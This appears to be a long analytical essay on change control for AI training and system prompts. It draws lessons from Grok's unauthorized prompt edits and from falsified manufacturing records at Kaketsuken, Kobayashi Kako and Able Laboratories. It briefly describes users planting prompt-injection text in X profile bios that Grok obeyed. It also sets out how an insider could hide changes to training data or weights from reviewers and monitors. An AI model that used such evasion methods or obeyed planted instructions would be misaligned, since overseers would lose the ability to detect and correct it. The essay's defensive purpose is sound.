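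The monitoring team's record is harder to assess. According to xAI, the faulty July update went live at about 11 PM on 7 July and stayed active for 16 hours, until about 3 PM the next day. The company said it noticed the bad responses that morning and began investigating at once. Even if people were watching all night, the problem continued through most of the next working day.

There is almost no evidence on whether the extra checks for employees work. xAI has not described them, and a lack of further scandals could mean that they work or that nobody has noticed further unreviewed edits. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gave xAI a failing grade, and its reviewers saw no evidence of a meaningful safety team. But they didn't inspect the prompt controls, and xAI did not answer the institute's survey. Employees could tell outsiders more, but one former engineer has sued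 xAI, alleging that it fired him for raising concerns about Grok's safety (Mullick, 2026, *Former xAI engineer alleges he was fired after raising Grok safety concerns*).

DiResta and Robertson (2026) reported in August, in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn't Tell Anyone*, that xAI's machine-written encyclopedia had gone months without reviewing edits and without disclosing it.

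In August 2026, Grok posted false accusations against Musk and called for an assassination. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator* (2026) attributes the prompt-injection explanation to Grok. Prompt injection means planting text where a model will read it and treat it as an instruction, and the article reports that users had exploited their X profile biographies to do this. A security researcher had warned xAI of a similar weakness in 2024, when Grok's system prompt began with the user's name, handle and location. The company closed his reports without treating them as faults to fix. Reviewing only employees' edits would not stop this kind of attack, because outsiders write part of what the model reads.

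Some of Grok's most criticised behaviour in 2026 came from features that xAI chose to offer. SpaceX, xAI's new parent company, told investors in its 2026 prospectus, the *S-1/A*, that the "Spicy" image mode and "Unhinged" voice mode were designed to be less restrained and carried a higher risk of explicit or exploitative content. It also disclosed investigations into allegations that people had used its AI products to make sexual images without consent. Change control can establish that a company approved such a mode, but not whether the decision was wise.

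### Why a change in the weights would be harder to find

Users caught the February and May edits because the effects were visible. In February, they could also get Grok to quote the offending line, which anyone could understand. The May edit was noticeable because it worked badly, affecting conversations that had nothing to do with South Africa. If it had affected only conversations about South Africa, people might have attributed the answers to Grok's usual politics. AI Futures Project's *Make The Prompt Public* imagines a later Grok that guides users towards pro-Musk opinions in ways that are hard to identify, and argues for publishing prompts in full to prevent this.

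Publishing the prompt would not reveal the same behaviour if somebody had trained it into the weights, because the prompt would contain no line describing it. The Decoder reported that Grok's answers about Musk and misinformation remained softer after xAI removed the February instruction, and suggested that the company might be using other controls, such as further training. That is speculation, since changes in Grok's search results could also have altered its answers. Babuschkin replied "Good point" when someone called for openness about controls outside the prompt.

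A change made through training would also be slower to reverse. xAI could restore an old prompt by replacing a text file. To remove a behaviour from the weights, a company would have to return to a checkpoint saved before the change and repeat all the later training, or train the model further and hope that this removed the behaviour rather than hiding it. Without reliable records of what went into each training run, the company would not know which checkpoints predated the change.

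## Kaketsuken, 1974 to 2015: batch records written to match the approved process

Records help people trace a change only if they describe the work that was done. In 2015, inspectors discovered that staff at Kaketsuken, a Japanese maker of vaccines and blood products, had been writing production records that matched the approved process while workers followed a different one. This had gone on for about twenty years. Kaketsuken (the Chemo-Sero-Therapeutic Research Institute) was a foundation based in Kumamoto, and press reports said it made nearly a third of Japan's vaccines (Fierce Pharma, *Japan's Kaketsuken at center of major vaccine, blood product records fraud*).

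Most of what the public knows comes from a committee that Kaketsuken set up in September 2015. Its six members included lawyers, victims of harmful medicines and experts on drug regulation, and they finished their report, *調査結果報告書* (2015), that November. A patient-safety group, 薬害オンブズパースン会議 (2016), gave further details from the full report in a letter urging the health minister to seek prosecutions.

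### Thirty-one departures

The committee found 31 departures from the approved process, affecting 12 products made from blood plasma. The earliest began by about 1974, in the production of albumin, a blood protein. Most of the others date from the 1980s and early 1990s, when manufacturers were switching to heat-treated blood products because unheated ones had infected Japanese patients with HIV. The government also wanted Japan to produce all its own blood products. The committee said that the head of Kaketsuken's plasma division had pushed hard to get products out early and keep supplies steady. It also said that the rules were looser then and that Kaketsuken had taught its staff little about them.

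The patients' group describes two of the departures. The first concerned Novact M, a clotting medicine. During clinical trials in about 1989, staff found that the clotting factor was becoming active partway through production, which ruined its effect. They fixed this by adding heparin, which stops blood from clotting, at an early step. If Kaketsuken had included the heparin in its application, the regulator might have asked for new trials, and several other products that went through the same early step might each have needed a new approval. Kaketsuken therefore obtained approval for the process without heparin but kept adding it.

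The second departure involved Anthrobin P, a product that helps prevent clots. The approved process purified the plasma with ammonium sulphate three times. The third round would have meant working late into the night, so staff left it out. Kaketsuken never asked the regulator to approve the shorter process, because it made the product under licence from a foreign company and the licence did not allow a different method.

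Neither change was meant to harm anyone. The heparin solved a technical problem, and a competent change-control process might well have approved it. In both cases people avoided asking for approval because the review could have been slow or expensive, or could have ended in refusal.

### Why comparing documents could not find them

The committee's definition of a departure, in a footnote, explains why these lasted so long. It counted a case only if the factory's product standards and manufacturing instructions matched the approved filing but the actual work did not. In drug-manufacturing terms, the master record was correct and workers did not follow it.

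For Anthrobin P, the filing and the master record both specified three rounds of purification, but the plant carried out two. An honest batch record would have listed two and exposed the difference. Instead, somebody wrote three, like the tablet-plant operator who writes "30", so all the documents matched each other but not the actual production.

A witness or the equipment's own log can expose such a discrepancy, and so can records that other people keep for other purposes. The third round would have run late into the night, so an inspector could have checked the payroll records to see whether anyone was being paid for those hours. A heparin supplier's delivery figures would also have been hard to explain if no approved process used that much heparin.

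Document checks work when the records are accurate. In December 2015 another Japanese vaccine maker, 日本BCG (2016), compared its production records with its approvals, and says it found several discrepancies and reported them immediately. Inspectors arrived the next month and confirmed that some production was in an area the company had never registered. This was also a failure of change control, but the company had recorded it accurately.

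### Two sets of records

The false records began on a small scale. By about 1995, the team that made a clotting product called Confact F was keeping two production records, a true one and one that matched the approved process. The committee concluded that the managers above the team must have known.

In about 1997, Kaketsuken heard that government inspections would become stricter and more regular from the following year. A section manager in the plasma division then told staff to make sure that inspectors did not discover the departures. According to the patients' group, staff took these steps over the following years:

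- They produced true and false versions of the production records, in different typefaces so that they could tell them apart.
- They gave decimal page numbers to the pages of the true records that described unapproved steps, so that they could pull those pages out quickly when inspectors came.
- They falsified the stock ledger for reagents (the chemicals used in production), because the real quantities would have contradicted the false records.
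- They rewrote old records, had people with similar handwriting imitate the approval signatures, and exposed the paper to ultraviolet light to make it look old.
- They wrote answers to the questions inspectors were likely to ask, all based on the approved process, and rehearsed them.

A false batch record is easy to write, but every other record of the same events, such as the reagent ledger, must be falsified to match it. Kaketsuken could do this because its plasma division controlled the ledger, the old files and the people inspectors would interview. Falsifying records held by somebody else would have been much harder.

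The true records presumably survived because workers could not make a consistent product from instructions that left out the heparin. In any long-running concealment of this kind, an accurate record has to exist somewhere, and an investigator can look for it. ByteDance's team similarly found its strongest evidence in the intern's own directory.

The deception also spread to new products. When Kaketsuken applied for approval of a medicine called Byclot in 2014, it wrote a false application because an accurate one would have revealed existing departures.

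### The managers who knew

Kaketsuken had a quality control department, a quality assurance department and internal auditors, but none of them exposed the departures from the approved process. According to the committee, this was because the plasma division hid its work so thoroughly that ordinary checks failed, and because some managers in the two quality departments knew about the departures and the false records and deliberately kept quiet.

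A quality manager who rejected a batch or reported the matter to the directors would not have achieved much, because some of the directors already knew and did not want it written down. The president and his predecessor had both come from the plasma side of the business, and the committee found that they and some of the other directors had knowingly let the practice continue. The committee therefore treated the affair as a failure of the whole institute.

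### Twenty-one inspections and a letter

Japan's Pharmaceuticals and Medical Devices Agency (PMDA), which inspects drug plants, counted 21 on-site inspections of Kaketsuken over 10 years, none of which detected the problems (Pharma Japan, *Problems at Kaketsuken Remained Undetected Despite 21 On-Site Inspections over 10-Year Period*, 2015).

The 21 inspections that missed the false records were not independent. Staff had prepared for inspectors who would read records and question people, and preparation that worked once would probably work again. Independent inspections would have been less likely to fail 21 times in a row. If each had a 10 percent chance of uncovering the false records, the probability that all 21 would miss them is 0.9^21, or about 11 percent. With a 20 percent chance per inspection, it falls below 1 percent. Some of the 21 visits may also have concerned vaccines rather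 than plasma products. When audits are similar, a company that passes ten of them has shown much less than ten times as much as a company that passes one.

A tip finally exposed Kaketsuken. A health ministry timeline begins in 2015 with a letter about the company's blood products. Inspectors visited in May and found both the unapproved methods and the separate false records. On 5 June the ministry stopped shipments of the 12 products.

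Kaketsuken first gave a different account of how the problem was discovered. *平成27年度第２回 血液事業部会運営委員会議事要旨（案）* (2015), a meeting summary by the health ministry (厚生労働省), records that on 21 July Kaketsuken corrected statements it had made to a government committee on blood products on 23 June. Pharma Japan's *Kaketsuken Withdraws Earlier Explanation of Blood Products Scandal* (2015) reports that the correction concerned the discovery, and that the discovery began with information given to the ministry. The patients' group says the informant was an employee. The reversal is a reason to be cautious about any company's account of how it found its own misconduct, including xAI's.

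Inspections seem useful for confirming a specific suspicion but poorly suited to forming one. The inspectors in May 2015 may have been no more skilled than earlier inspectors, but they knew what to look for. ByteDance's investigation also sped up once someone had a specific lead.

Tips are not dependable either. Japan's whistleblower protection law had been in force for nine years by then, but the patients' group cites a 2013 government survey in which only 10.5 percent of workers knew about the system. As a rough calculation, suppose that twenty people knew about the false records between 1998 and 2015, and that each had a 1 percent chance per year of reporting them effectively. The chance that nobody would do so in seventeen years would be about 3 percent, which suggests that the real yearly chance per person at Kaketsuken was well under 1 percent. Twenty is a guess, and the case is famous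 partly because the silence lasted so long, so this estimate is a poor guide to other companies.

People may also report a problem without result. In PMDA minutes from December 2015, a member of one of the agency's advisory committees recalled that news organisations had once received letters accusing another vaccine maker of writing new documents and ageing them with ultraviolet light. Reporters could not confirm the story, only one outlet ran anything, and the information apparently never reached the ministry. This is one person's recollection of an unproven allegation, but it shows how much the outcome of a tip depends on who receives it and whether they can act on it.

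### The penalty and its limits

The committee's findings became public on 2 December 2015, and ministry officials inspected the premises the next day, according to The Japan Times. On 8 January 2016 the ministry suspended Kaketsuken's business for 110 days, from 18 January to 6 May. The ministry later said that this was the longest suspension it had ever imposed, and that the conduct would normally have justified revoking the licence. It did not revoke it because some of Kaketsuken's products were essential to patients and Kaketsuken had said it was negotiating to transfer its business (厚生労働省, 2016). The minister also urged the institute to dissolve, according to Pharma Japan's *Kaketsuken Faces 110-Day Biz Suspension, Urged to Dissolve as Legal Entity* (2016).

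The suspension stopped shipments of only 8 of Kaketsuken's 35 products, because the other 27 had large market shares or no substitute. The patients' group objected that Kaketsuken could keep profiting from nearly 80 percent of its products, including some it had made improperly. The maximum fine for lying to inspectors was only 500,000 yen, less than $5,000 at the time. Regulators could not credibly threaten to close a supplier that patients depended on, and Kaketsuken's managers may have known it. An AI company might face a smaller version of this problem if the person who broke the rules is hard to replace, or if enforcing the rules means discarding an expensive model.

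The ministry also announced that it would inspect drug plants without warning, and in January 2016 it told every company to check whether its products matched their approvals. People from outside production had to do the checking, and they had to interview production staff as well as examine the records. The interviews were sensible because a worker may describe the real process without realising that it differs from the approved one.

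By the end of that exercise, 479 of 646 companies had reported discrepancies, affecting 22,297 of 32,466 products, or 69 percent. The discrepancies were minor, such as clerical errors and late updates about suppliers, and the ministry said that none was serious enough to have needed approval in advance. But companies were reporting on themselves, and one with a secret like Kaketsuken's had every reason to leave it out, so the rest of the industry may or may not have had serious departures from approved processes. When two in three products fail to match their paperwork for harmless reasons, an inspector can learn very little from a mismatch alone.

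### Safety, and a later accusation that Kaketsuken disputed

The committee found no evidence that the departures had made the plasma products dangerous. The products had passed the national tests required before sale, the committee could not confirm any reports of serious side effects, and it saw nothing unreasonable in Kaketsuken's analysis of how the changes affected quality. Government scientists reached a similar view. According to a January 2016 notice for patients, the products met the national standards for quality and virus safety, and the heparin left in the final products was either unmeasurable or too little to have an effect.

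These findings are fairly reassuring, though an absence of reports is weak evidence when patients are already seriously ill and doctors have no reason to suspect the medicine. They also mean that better testing of the finished product would probably not have exposed Kaketsuken, because a test can only find a difference that remains in the product, and a laboratory was unlikely to detect such a small amount of heparin.

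In a separate dispute over vaccines, the ministry ordered Kaketsuken in September 2015 to report every difference between its approvals and its actual production. Kaketsuken relied on two earlier surveys and left out some items that may have qualified as differences. The committee considered this a breach of the order but did not find that Kaketsuken had meant to hide anything. By the end of May 2016, Kaketsuken had obtained approvals that were supposed to resolve all the remaining differences.

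Inspectors returned that September, and the ministry then accused Kaketsuken of making Encevac, a vaccine against Japanese encephalitis, from materials that had skipped some of the approved steps for inactivating pathogens. Kaketsuken denied this and said the ministry had misread an ambiguous statement in the approval document, according to Pharma Japan's *Kaketsuken Denies Unauthorized Manufacturing or Cover-up, Blames Ambiguity in Approval Doc* (2016). The ministry had already rejected Kaketsuken's version of the facts in a press release of 7 October.

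Kaketsuken's history made its denial hard to believe, but the defence was not absurd, because honest people can disagree about whether someone departed from a vaguely worded approved process. The same would be true of a training plan whose only instruction on data was "filter the data for quality". A plan has to specify the exact files and settings before anyone can tell whether a run followed it.

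Inspectors made two unannounced visits to Kaketsuken in 2017, and in May 2018 they confirmed that all of its plasma products complied with GMP, according to a ministry note on the resumption of normal shipments.

### What a lone researcher could copy

Kaketsuken's concealment was the work of a division. A manager ordered it, the people who kept the ledgers cooperated, and the directors tolerated it. A researcher acting alone has no such help, and cannot rehearse a colleague's answers or tell the data team to rewrite its records. Checking a run against records that other people hold should therefore work better against one researcher than it would have against the plasma division.

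That advantage disappears if one researcher keeps all the records. In a small AI team, the same person may propose a training run, prepare its data, start it and write the summary that everyone else reads. That person could produce a false account without accomplices. Restoring the dates on altered files, as alleged at ByteDance, serves the same purpose as ageing paper under an ultraviolet lamp.

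A lone researcher also has no accomplices who might write to a ministry, as one of the many people who knew Kaketsuken's secret eventually seems to have done. A tip about an undisclosed change to a training run would come only if a colleague happened to notice something. Whistleblowing ended the Kaketsuken case, but an AI company that relies on it to catch lone researchers would be using it where it is least likely to work.

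Training has a large advantage over plasma processing because the work itself takes place on computers. The system that starts a training run can hash each file as it loads it and write the result to a tamper-evident log that the researcher does not control. A reviewer could then compare the approved plan with what the machines loaded, instead of with what the researcher wrote down afterwards. This would catch the digital equivalent of Kaketsuken's departures, in which the plan and the run's settings name the same dataset but the file under that name is not the approved one.

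The parallel with Kaketsuken would be much closer if an AI company's leaders ordered the deception. Detection would then depend on outside inspectors with access to the systems themselves, or on an employee willing to contact those inspectors.

Kaketsuken's motives apply to a lone researcher more directly than its methods do. Its staff hid their use of heparin partly because a sensible fix to one shared step could have required new applications for several products. AI teams also share steps, and if correcting one dataset requires new approval for every model that uses it, a researcher with a deadline will be tempted to correct it without reporting the change. A company could reduce that temptation by approving the shared dataset once for every run that uses it and by answering small requests within hours. It could also let people report past departures from the approved process without punishment,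 so that someone who took a shortcut does not have to falsify records later to hide it.

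## Kobayashi Kako, 2020: when the second person was missing

Kaketsuken's false records hid departures that, as far as anyone could tell, harmed no patient. Five years after inspectors exposed those records, similar record-keeping at Kobayashi Kako, a generic drug maker in Japan's Fukui Prefecture, allowed a sleeping drug into an antifungal tablet. The company required a second person to check each weighing. The batch record had two signatures, but investigators could not find anyone who had checked the ingredient that went wrong.

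The mix-up happened by accident during a production step that the company had kept out of its official records for three years. Most of the public evidence comes from a company-appointed committee of two lawyers and a pharmaceutical scientist. They and their staff interviewed 89 people and published a summary of their findings, *調査結果報告書（概要版）* (2021).

### The patients

The tablets contained itraconazole, which treats fungal infections such as athlete's foot. In one batch of 929 boxes, each tablet also contained about 5 mg of rilmazafone, a sleeping drug normally taken as a single 2 mg dose at bedtime. A patient on the standard eight tablets a day would have taken about 20 times the normal dose of rilmazafone.

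Japan's health ministry (厚生労働省, 2021) counted 344 patients who had been prescribed tablets from the batch. Of these, 324 took them and 245 suffered harm, including dizziness and loss of consciousness. The ministry also counted 38 driving accidents and 41 patients who were taken to hospital by ambulance or admitted. Two patients died, but the ministry listed the causal link as unknown. Pharma Japan's *2nd Death Reported for Tainted Itraconazole User, Doctor Says Causal Link Unlikely* reports that a doctor thought the link unlikely in the second case. The committee nevertheless wrote of lives lost because of the medicine.

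The company began receiving reports of side effects in late November 2020. On 3 December a hospital reported six cases at once, all from the same batch. At about ten that night, staff found a lot number for rilmazafone in the production notes, and the company announced a recall the next day.

### A top-up that nobody had approved

In the approved process, workers dissolved 5 kg of itraconazole, sprayed it onto a powder to make granules, and blended the granules with other ingredients. After production moved to a new building in 2009, the tablets repeatedly failed a test of how quickly they dissolved. Development and production staff changed the process in about 2011 and again in 2017, when they began adding another 0.5 kg of itraconazole at the final blending. The company did not seek approval for either change or validate the new process.

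Change control should have stopped the top-up at this point. If someone had filed a change request, the company would have had to test the new process and apply to the regulator, or stop selling the tablets. Staff told the committee they had no time to test and apply, because an application could take one or two years and competitors would win the market in the meantime.

Workers followed unofficial instruction sheets instead of the master record. These sheets existed for 313 of the 360 products made at the company's Yachi site. Workers noted on the sheets what they had really done, then copied the approved figures into the batch record. Because the scale's printouts also had to match, some workers printed the weight when it reached the approved amount and then added more. Others put calibration weights on the scale until it showed the right figure. One employee was assigned to check printouts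 from the main weighing step, and had any that didn't match the batch record redone the same way.

### Two signatures and no second weigher

The final blending of the contaminated batch took place on 24 June 2020. A night-shift worker went to a storeroom for itraconazole, which came in a fibre drum, and brought back rilmazafone, a sleeping drug that came in a silver can. Both containers had labels. The worker could not remember picking up the can, and the committee never established how anyone could confuse the two. On the unofficial sheet, the worker wrote the lot number "RL-1906", although itraconazole's lot numbers had ten digits. The day shift then blended 488 g of rilmazafone into the batch.

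The committee thought that dual sign-off, had workers followed it, would very probably have caught this. Managers already knew that workers were skipping the check, because an earlier omission had led to another weighing error, which staff discovered before shipment. Managers retrained the workers, put up posters and, from June 2020, assigned particular people to do the checking. But there were too few workers to weigh in pairs, especially at night. Workers told the committee that when nobody had done the check, they asked whoever was in the control room to sign the second box.

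A barcode scan could also have exposed the error. Since April 2020, workers had been supposed to scan each container with a handheld terminal that displayed the ingredient's name. The stock system contains scans for the other ingredients in the final blending but not for the one mistaken for itraconazole. At that time, workers generally did not scan ingredients missing from the batch record, and the record had no line for the top-up.

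Another employee compared the weights, the batch record and the stock data within a day or so of each weighing, but had time to do this only for the main weighing step, not the final blending. The day-shift worker checked the names and quantities on the sheet but did not know what the lot numbers should look like, and both drugs are white powders.

The secret top-up created an opportunity for a mix-up and also took the ingredient outside the checks that depended on the official record. Similarly, if a researcher adds a harmless but unrecorded dataset to an AI training run, nobody would compare its hash with an approved one, so a mistake or a colleague's tampering could go unnoticed.

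### A failed test and an unexplained peak

The laboratory's first test of the unpackaged tablets could have stopped the batch. It found 92.1 percent of the intended amount of itraconazole, below the lower limit of 95 percent. A more experienced tester then repeated the test, but ground the tablets in a machine instead of a mortar and used a different solvent, on a supervisor's instructions. The approved test method allowed neither change. The new results were 97.3 and 97.4 percent, so the laboratory dismissed the first result as a testing error. Kobayashi Kako later confirmed that the altered method gives higher readings.

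The test also produced a chart showing each substance as a peak, and this batch had a peak that other batches lacked. The second tester noticed it and told the supervisor, who judged it too small to matter, partly because the software was set to leave peaks of that size out of its report. The tablets also dissolved differently from earlier batches, though within the limits, and nobody asked why.

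The laboratory should have investigated the failed result, including what happened in production, before accepting a retest. Batch-record review was the last control before release, but a reviewer would have found a passing result and a batch record that matched the master record. Quality staff also said they had too little time to examine the data because shipping dates were close.

The laboratory usually worked this way. The company reviewed 17,042 tests and found 271 batches that staff had retested after a failure. It judged that staff had handled 160 of those batches improperly. Testers told the committee that they were under pressure not to fail a batch. Some had objected when supervisors told them to record a failure as their own mistake, but others had stopped objecting.

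### False records across the company

In 2016, Kobayashi Kako had a chance to admit what it was doing. After the Kaketsuken case, the ministry told every drug maker to compare its products with their approvals. The company found many serious discrepancies, including those in the itraconazole tablets, but managers decided to report only the minor ones. That year's reassuring national figures therefore omitted serious discrepancies from at least one company.

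By January 2021, the company had found that actual production differed from what was approved for 131 of 360 products at Yachi and 52 of 143 at its other site, Seima. Staff had hidden the unofficial sheets from inspectors and rewritten equipment logs, dividing the pages among themselves so that the handwriting would vary. Laboratory staff had also skipped some tests and invented the results.

Seima's scales were connected to a computer system, but workers could still falsify records. They weighed the approved amount, pressed a button to log it, and then removed or added material. The logged weight was accurate when they pressed the button but not when the ingredient went into the batch. An AI company could make the same mistake by hashing a dataset when a reviewer approves it but not when the training run loads it.

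One sign of trouble was how few deviations the Yachi site recorded, never more than three a year until 2015. The number rose to 93 in 2018, after the company set up a separate quality assurance department there. Even then, workers did not report everything. In October 2020 they found red specks in a product, picked them out by eye and carried on.

The committee also found fabricated documents in applications for new products. Staff had taken samples out of six-month stability tests early and backdated the records to make it look as if the full time had passed. They had also signed certificates for clinical trial audits that nobody had carried out.

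On 9 February 2021, Fukui Prefecture suspended the Yachi plant and the company's prescription-drug business for 116 days, six days longer than Kaketsuken's suspension. It also suspended Seima for 60 days. According to a health ministry timeline, the ministry revoked the approvals of 12 products on 28 April because of false statements in the applications, and in May it ordered three companies that had developed products with Kobayashi Kako to improve their operations.

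The company's president had blamed human error. An early PMDA summary listed the direct cause as an ingredient mix-up and inadequate checks. The committee rejected "human error" as an explanation, arguing that drug manufacturing is supposed to be safe even when people make mistakes, and that management had knowingly left the procedures out of control. That seems right, because even if a more careful worker had prevented this accident, the same procedures would have allowed another.

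As part of its response, the ministry told manufacturers on the day of the suspension to have someone other than the operator present at important weighing steps, or to use an equally strong control. This assumes that a second person catches errors, but the evidence for that is weaker than one might expect.

### Independent and primed checks in hospitals

Most of the evidence comes from hospitals, because nurses often have to check drugs in pairs. In an independent check, the second nurse works out the right drug and dose from the prescription without being told the first nurse's answer, and then the two compare answers. In a primed check, the first nurse shares information that may influence the second, for example by holding up a syringe and saying what is in it. The second nurse tends to look for agreement.

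A second check helps only if it catches errors the first person missed. Suppose each nurse alone misses one error in ten. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only one error in a hundred. But if priming causes the second nurse to miss eight in ten of the errors that got past the first, the pair will miss eight in a hundred, hardly better than one nurse alone.

*Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama et al., 2020) reviewed 13 studies, ten of them observational and three randomised trials, including one in a simulated setting. Koyama and colleagues rated only three studies as good quality. One of those linked double-checking to fewer errors, another found no link, and the third only measured how often nurses followed the rule. None of the 13 studies examined whether double-checking reduced harm to patients, and only three reported whether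 and how they distinguished independent checks from primed ones. The reviewers concluded there was too little evidence to say two people did better than one.

Westbrook and colleagues (2021) then published a much larger observational study, *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*. Observers followed 298 nurses at a children's hospital as they gave 5,140 doses, and a reviewer who did not know which doses had been double-checked looked for errors. The hospital required a double check for 3,563 of the doses. Nurses did a primed check on 3,296 of these and an independent check on only 36.

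Where checks were compulsory, the odds of an error were 11 percent lower with a double check, but the uncertainty ranged from 35 percent lower to 21 percent higher. The study provides no good evidence that compulsory primed checks help, and its 36 independent checks are too few to show much about that kind. Where checks were optional, the odds of an error were 29 percent lower when nurses chose to do one. Perhaps people check more carefully when they have decided a check is worthwhile, but the nurses who volunteered may have been more careful anyway. Each check took 6.4 minutes on average, or about 107 hours per thousand doses.

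A small randomised trial is more encouraging about mistakes like the one at Kobayashi Kako. In *A Randomized Controlled Trial on the Effect of a Double Check on the Detection of Medication Errors*, Douglass and colleagues (2018) had 43 pairs of nurses treat a simulated patient and planted two errors. One was a vial of the wrong drug, which 54 percent of the single-check group and all of the double-check group noticed. The other was a wrong dose for the patient's weight, which 9 percent of the single-check group and still only 33 percent of the double-check group noticed. These figures are very uncertain because there were so few pairs, but the pattern is plausible, since a nurse can spot the wrong drug by reading the label but has to redo the calculation to find a wrong dose.

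### What code reviewers miss

Code review is the nearest equivalent in AI development. It is normally a primed check, because the reviewer sees the author's explanation along with the change.

Experiments with known defects suggest that reviewers miss many of them. In *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review* (2013), Edmundson and colleagues hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities, and none of them found all seven. In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021), Braz and colleagues gave 146 participants a change containing a common and well-understood security flaw. Even after the researchers warned them of a vulnerability, 60 could not find it.

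In *Less is More* (2022), a second experiment with 150 participants, Braz and colleagues found that reviewers were about eight times as likely to detect a vulnerability if the instructions asked them to focus on security. Adding a security checklist did not significantly improve on that. An AI company could apply this with little effort by asking reviewers whether a change could give a model hidden behaviour, as well as whether the code works.

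AI assistance can prime reviewers too. Tufano and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, recorded 29 experts reviewing programs, some of whom started from a review written by a language model. Those who had the model's review focused on the places it flagged and searched less elsewhere. They found more low-severity problems but no more high-severity ones, and saved no time. Today's models are much better at finding bugs, so an AI reviewer may now catch more than these experts did. But a person who reads the AI's review first is still primed by it, and the temptation to rely on that review grows as AI writes more of the code.

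These experiments probably overstate how well reviewers would do against an insider. The participants knew they were in a study, and the flaws were of familiar kinds. A researcher who wants to hide a change can choose a form that colleagues are unlikely to question, and may know who reviews carelessly and when.

### What a second signature on a training run should mean

A second reviewer needs to see the change itself, not just the researcher's description of it. For code and settings, the reviewer needs a complete comparison with the last approved version, produced by a system the researcher does not control. For a dataset, the reviewer needs a list of the files added, removed or altered, and a sample the researcher did not choose. The reviewer should also see any earlier failed tests. The supervisor at Kobayashi Kako knew about the failed result and the strange peak, but a reviewer who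 saw only the final figures would have had no reason to object.

The reviewer could also look at the comparison before reading the researcher's explanation, and write a sentence or two on what the change would do to the model. If the two accounts differ, the reviewer and the researcher can discuss why. This takes longer than clicking "approve", so a company would have to reserve it for changes that could affect a released model and let software confirm that everything else is unchanged.

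The reviewer's signature should apply to the exact files they examined, and the system should prevent a release run from starting without it. Otherwise people can sign afterwards, as they did in the control room at Yachi, or bypass the review, as somebody did with Grok's prompt. Kobayashi Kako's barcode system did not enforce its check, because it depended on workers choosing to scan.

A reviewer from another team would be more independent than a close colleague, but might not understand the change. A better choice is probably someone who knows the work but does not report to the researcher, did not help make the change and will not miss a deadline if it is rejected. The researcher should not choose the reviewer. For post-training data, where a few hundred examples can matter, two reviewers who write down their conclusions separately would be worth the extra time. The company also has to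 give them that time. Kobayashi Kako had a rule, posters and named checkers, but not enough people on the night shift.

A company can test its reviewers by occasionally submitting harmless changes with known defects and counting how many they catch. Some of these changes should have misleading descriptions, and a system should remove every test change before any real run. If reviewers catch three in ten, the company shouldn't treat a signature as strong evidence that a change is safe.

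Even a mediocre reviewer could deter some researchers, because they would have to show the change to a colleague and leave a permanent record of it. If the reviewer has a 30 percent chance of spotting a disguised change, a researcher who needs five such changes has about a 17 percent chance of getting all of them through, provided the reviews are independent. If the same trusting colleague reviews all five, the chance could be much higher.

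## Able Laboratories and AveXis: altered test data and audit trails nobody read

Even a careful second reviewer has to trust some things, especially the test results offered as evidence that a change did no harm. Two American companies gave the FDA false results of this kind. At Able Laboratories, a generic drug maker in New Jersey, chemists replaced failing results with passing ones for about six years, while the laboratory's software recorded what they did. At AveXis, a gene therapy company, the false entries concerned the deaths of mice, and the original records were mostly handwritten.

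### How Able turned failures into passes

Able's laboratory relied on chromatography, which charts each substance in a sample as a peak. Software calculates how much of the drug is present from the size of its peak. The result also depends on the sample weight and the settings for measuring the peak, both of which the analyst enters.

Able's procedures required an investigation whenever a result fell outside the limits. According to the FDA's inspection report (2005), analysts and supervisors instead ran the sample again or took a new one, swapped vials, or changed the weight or the settings, and then reported only the result that passed. They left the failures out of their notebooks. For one batch, they cut and pasted the headings on the charts so that a reviewer would think the tests had run in sequence.

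Some of these results had been far outside the limits. In a test of how well a heart drug dissolves, one tablet reached 30.9 percent when the minimum was 85 percent, and Able reported 102.8 percent. A nitroglycerin tablet, which patients put under the tongue for chest pain, tested at 75.8 percent of the intended strength, and Able reported 101.5 percent.

Able also used false results to justify a change to its process. In March 2004 it asked the FDA for permission to stop testing whether the powders in a painkiller containing propoxyphene were evenly mixed. Able left out failing results from 12 batches. In one batch, a sample from the blender contained 238.5 percent of the intended amount of propoxyphene and another contained 80.5 percent, but Able reported a range of about 95 to 105 percent. Poor sampling can cause such readings, so a laboratory has to investigate them. The FDA approved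 the request that September.

### Who was supposed to read the audit trail

The software had an audit trail that ran from installation and that nobody could switch off, according to *Able Laboratories Fraud Case* (McDowall, 2025), a column by a specialist in laboratory computing. The original failures also remained in the electronic files. The FDA's inspectors used this evidence to reconstruct the falsification, and they cited Able's quality unit for releasing batches without reviewing the electronic data or the audit trails. McDowall calls this the first citation for failing to review an audit trail.

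A rule requiring review might not have helped, because the quality unit would have done the reviewing and its head, Shashikant Shah, was one of the conspirators. The FDA's *Shashikant Shah* (2012), an order banning him from the industry for five years, explains that he ran quality control, quality assurance and regulatory affairs, and supervised as many as 100 people. He directed staff to write false notebook entries for a lithium drug, which the FDA approved in April 2003.

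Earlier inspectors missed the practice because they concentrated on paper records, which looked adequate. Able even passed several of the FDA's pre-approval inspections for new drugs. Redica's *Able Laboratories Inc. [South Plainfield / United States of America]*, a page from a company that collects inspection records, lists 13 known inspections of the site. One produced a list of objections on 22 February 2005, about ten weeks before the inspection that uncovered the fraud.

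As at Kaketsuken, insiders reported the falsification. Princeton Info's *Able Laboratories Turns Toes Up* summarises a newspaper investigation, which found that the discovery began with a recently hired chemist, who took a bottle of tablets that had failed its shelf-life test to the quality assurance manager. That manager and three executives whom Able had brought in to open a new plant then told the FDA. Able said, in Pharmaceutical Business Review's *Able suspends manufacturing, recalls all products*, that it had notified the FDA and begun an internal review after recalling several products earlier in the year. Both accounts could be true, since the people who went to the FDA were Able managers.

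It probably helped that most of these people were new and had taken no part in the fraud, and that the head of quality had retired the previous December. The chemists who took part had less freedom to speak. The newspaper reported that 19 of them had come from India on work visas and needed to keep their jobs to stay in the country. An AI company could deliberately bring in new people by regularly changing who runs the evaluations.

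### The recall and the guilty pleas

Able stopped shipping on 19 May 2005 and soon recalled all 3,184 batches it had on the market. Its recalls made up 45 of the 254 products in the FDA's recall listings that year, according to the Pink Sheet (2006), a trade publication. The company also withdrew at least five approved drug applications. Its share price fell 75 percent in a day, and it filed for bankruptcy in July.

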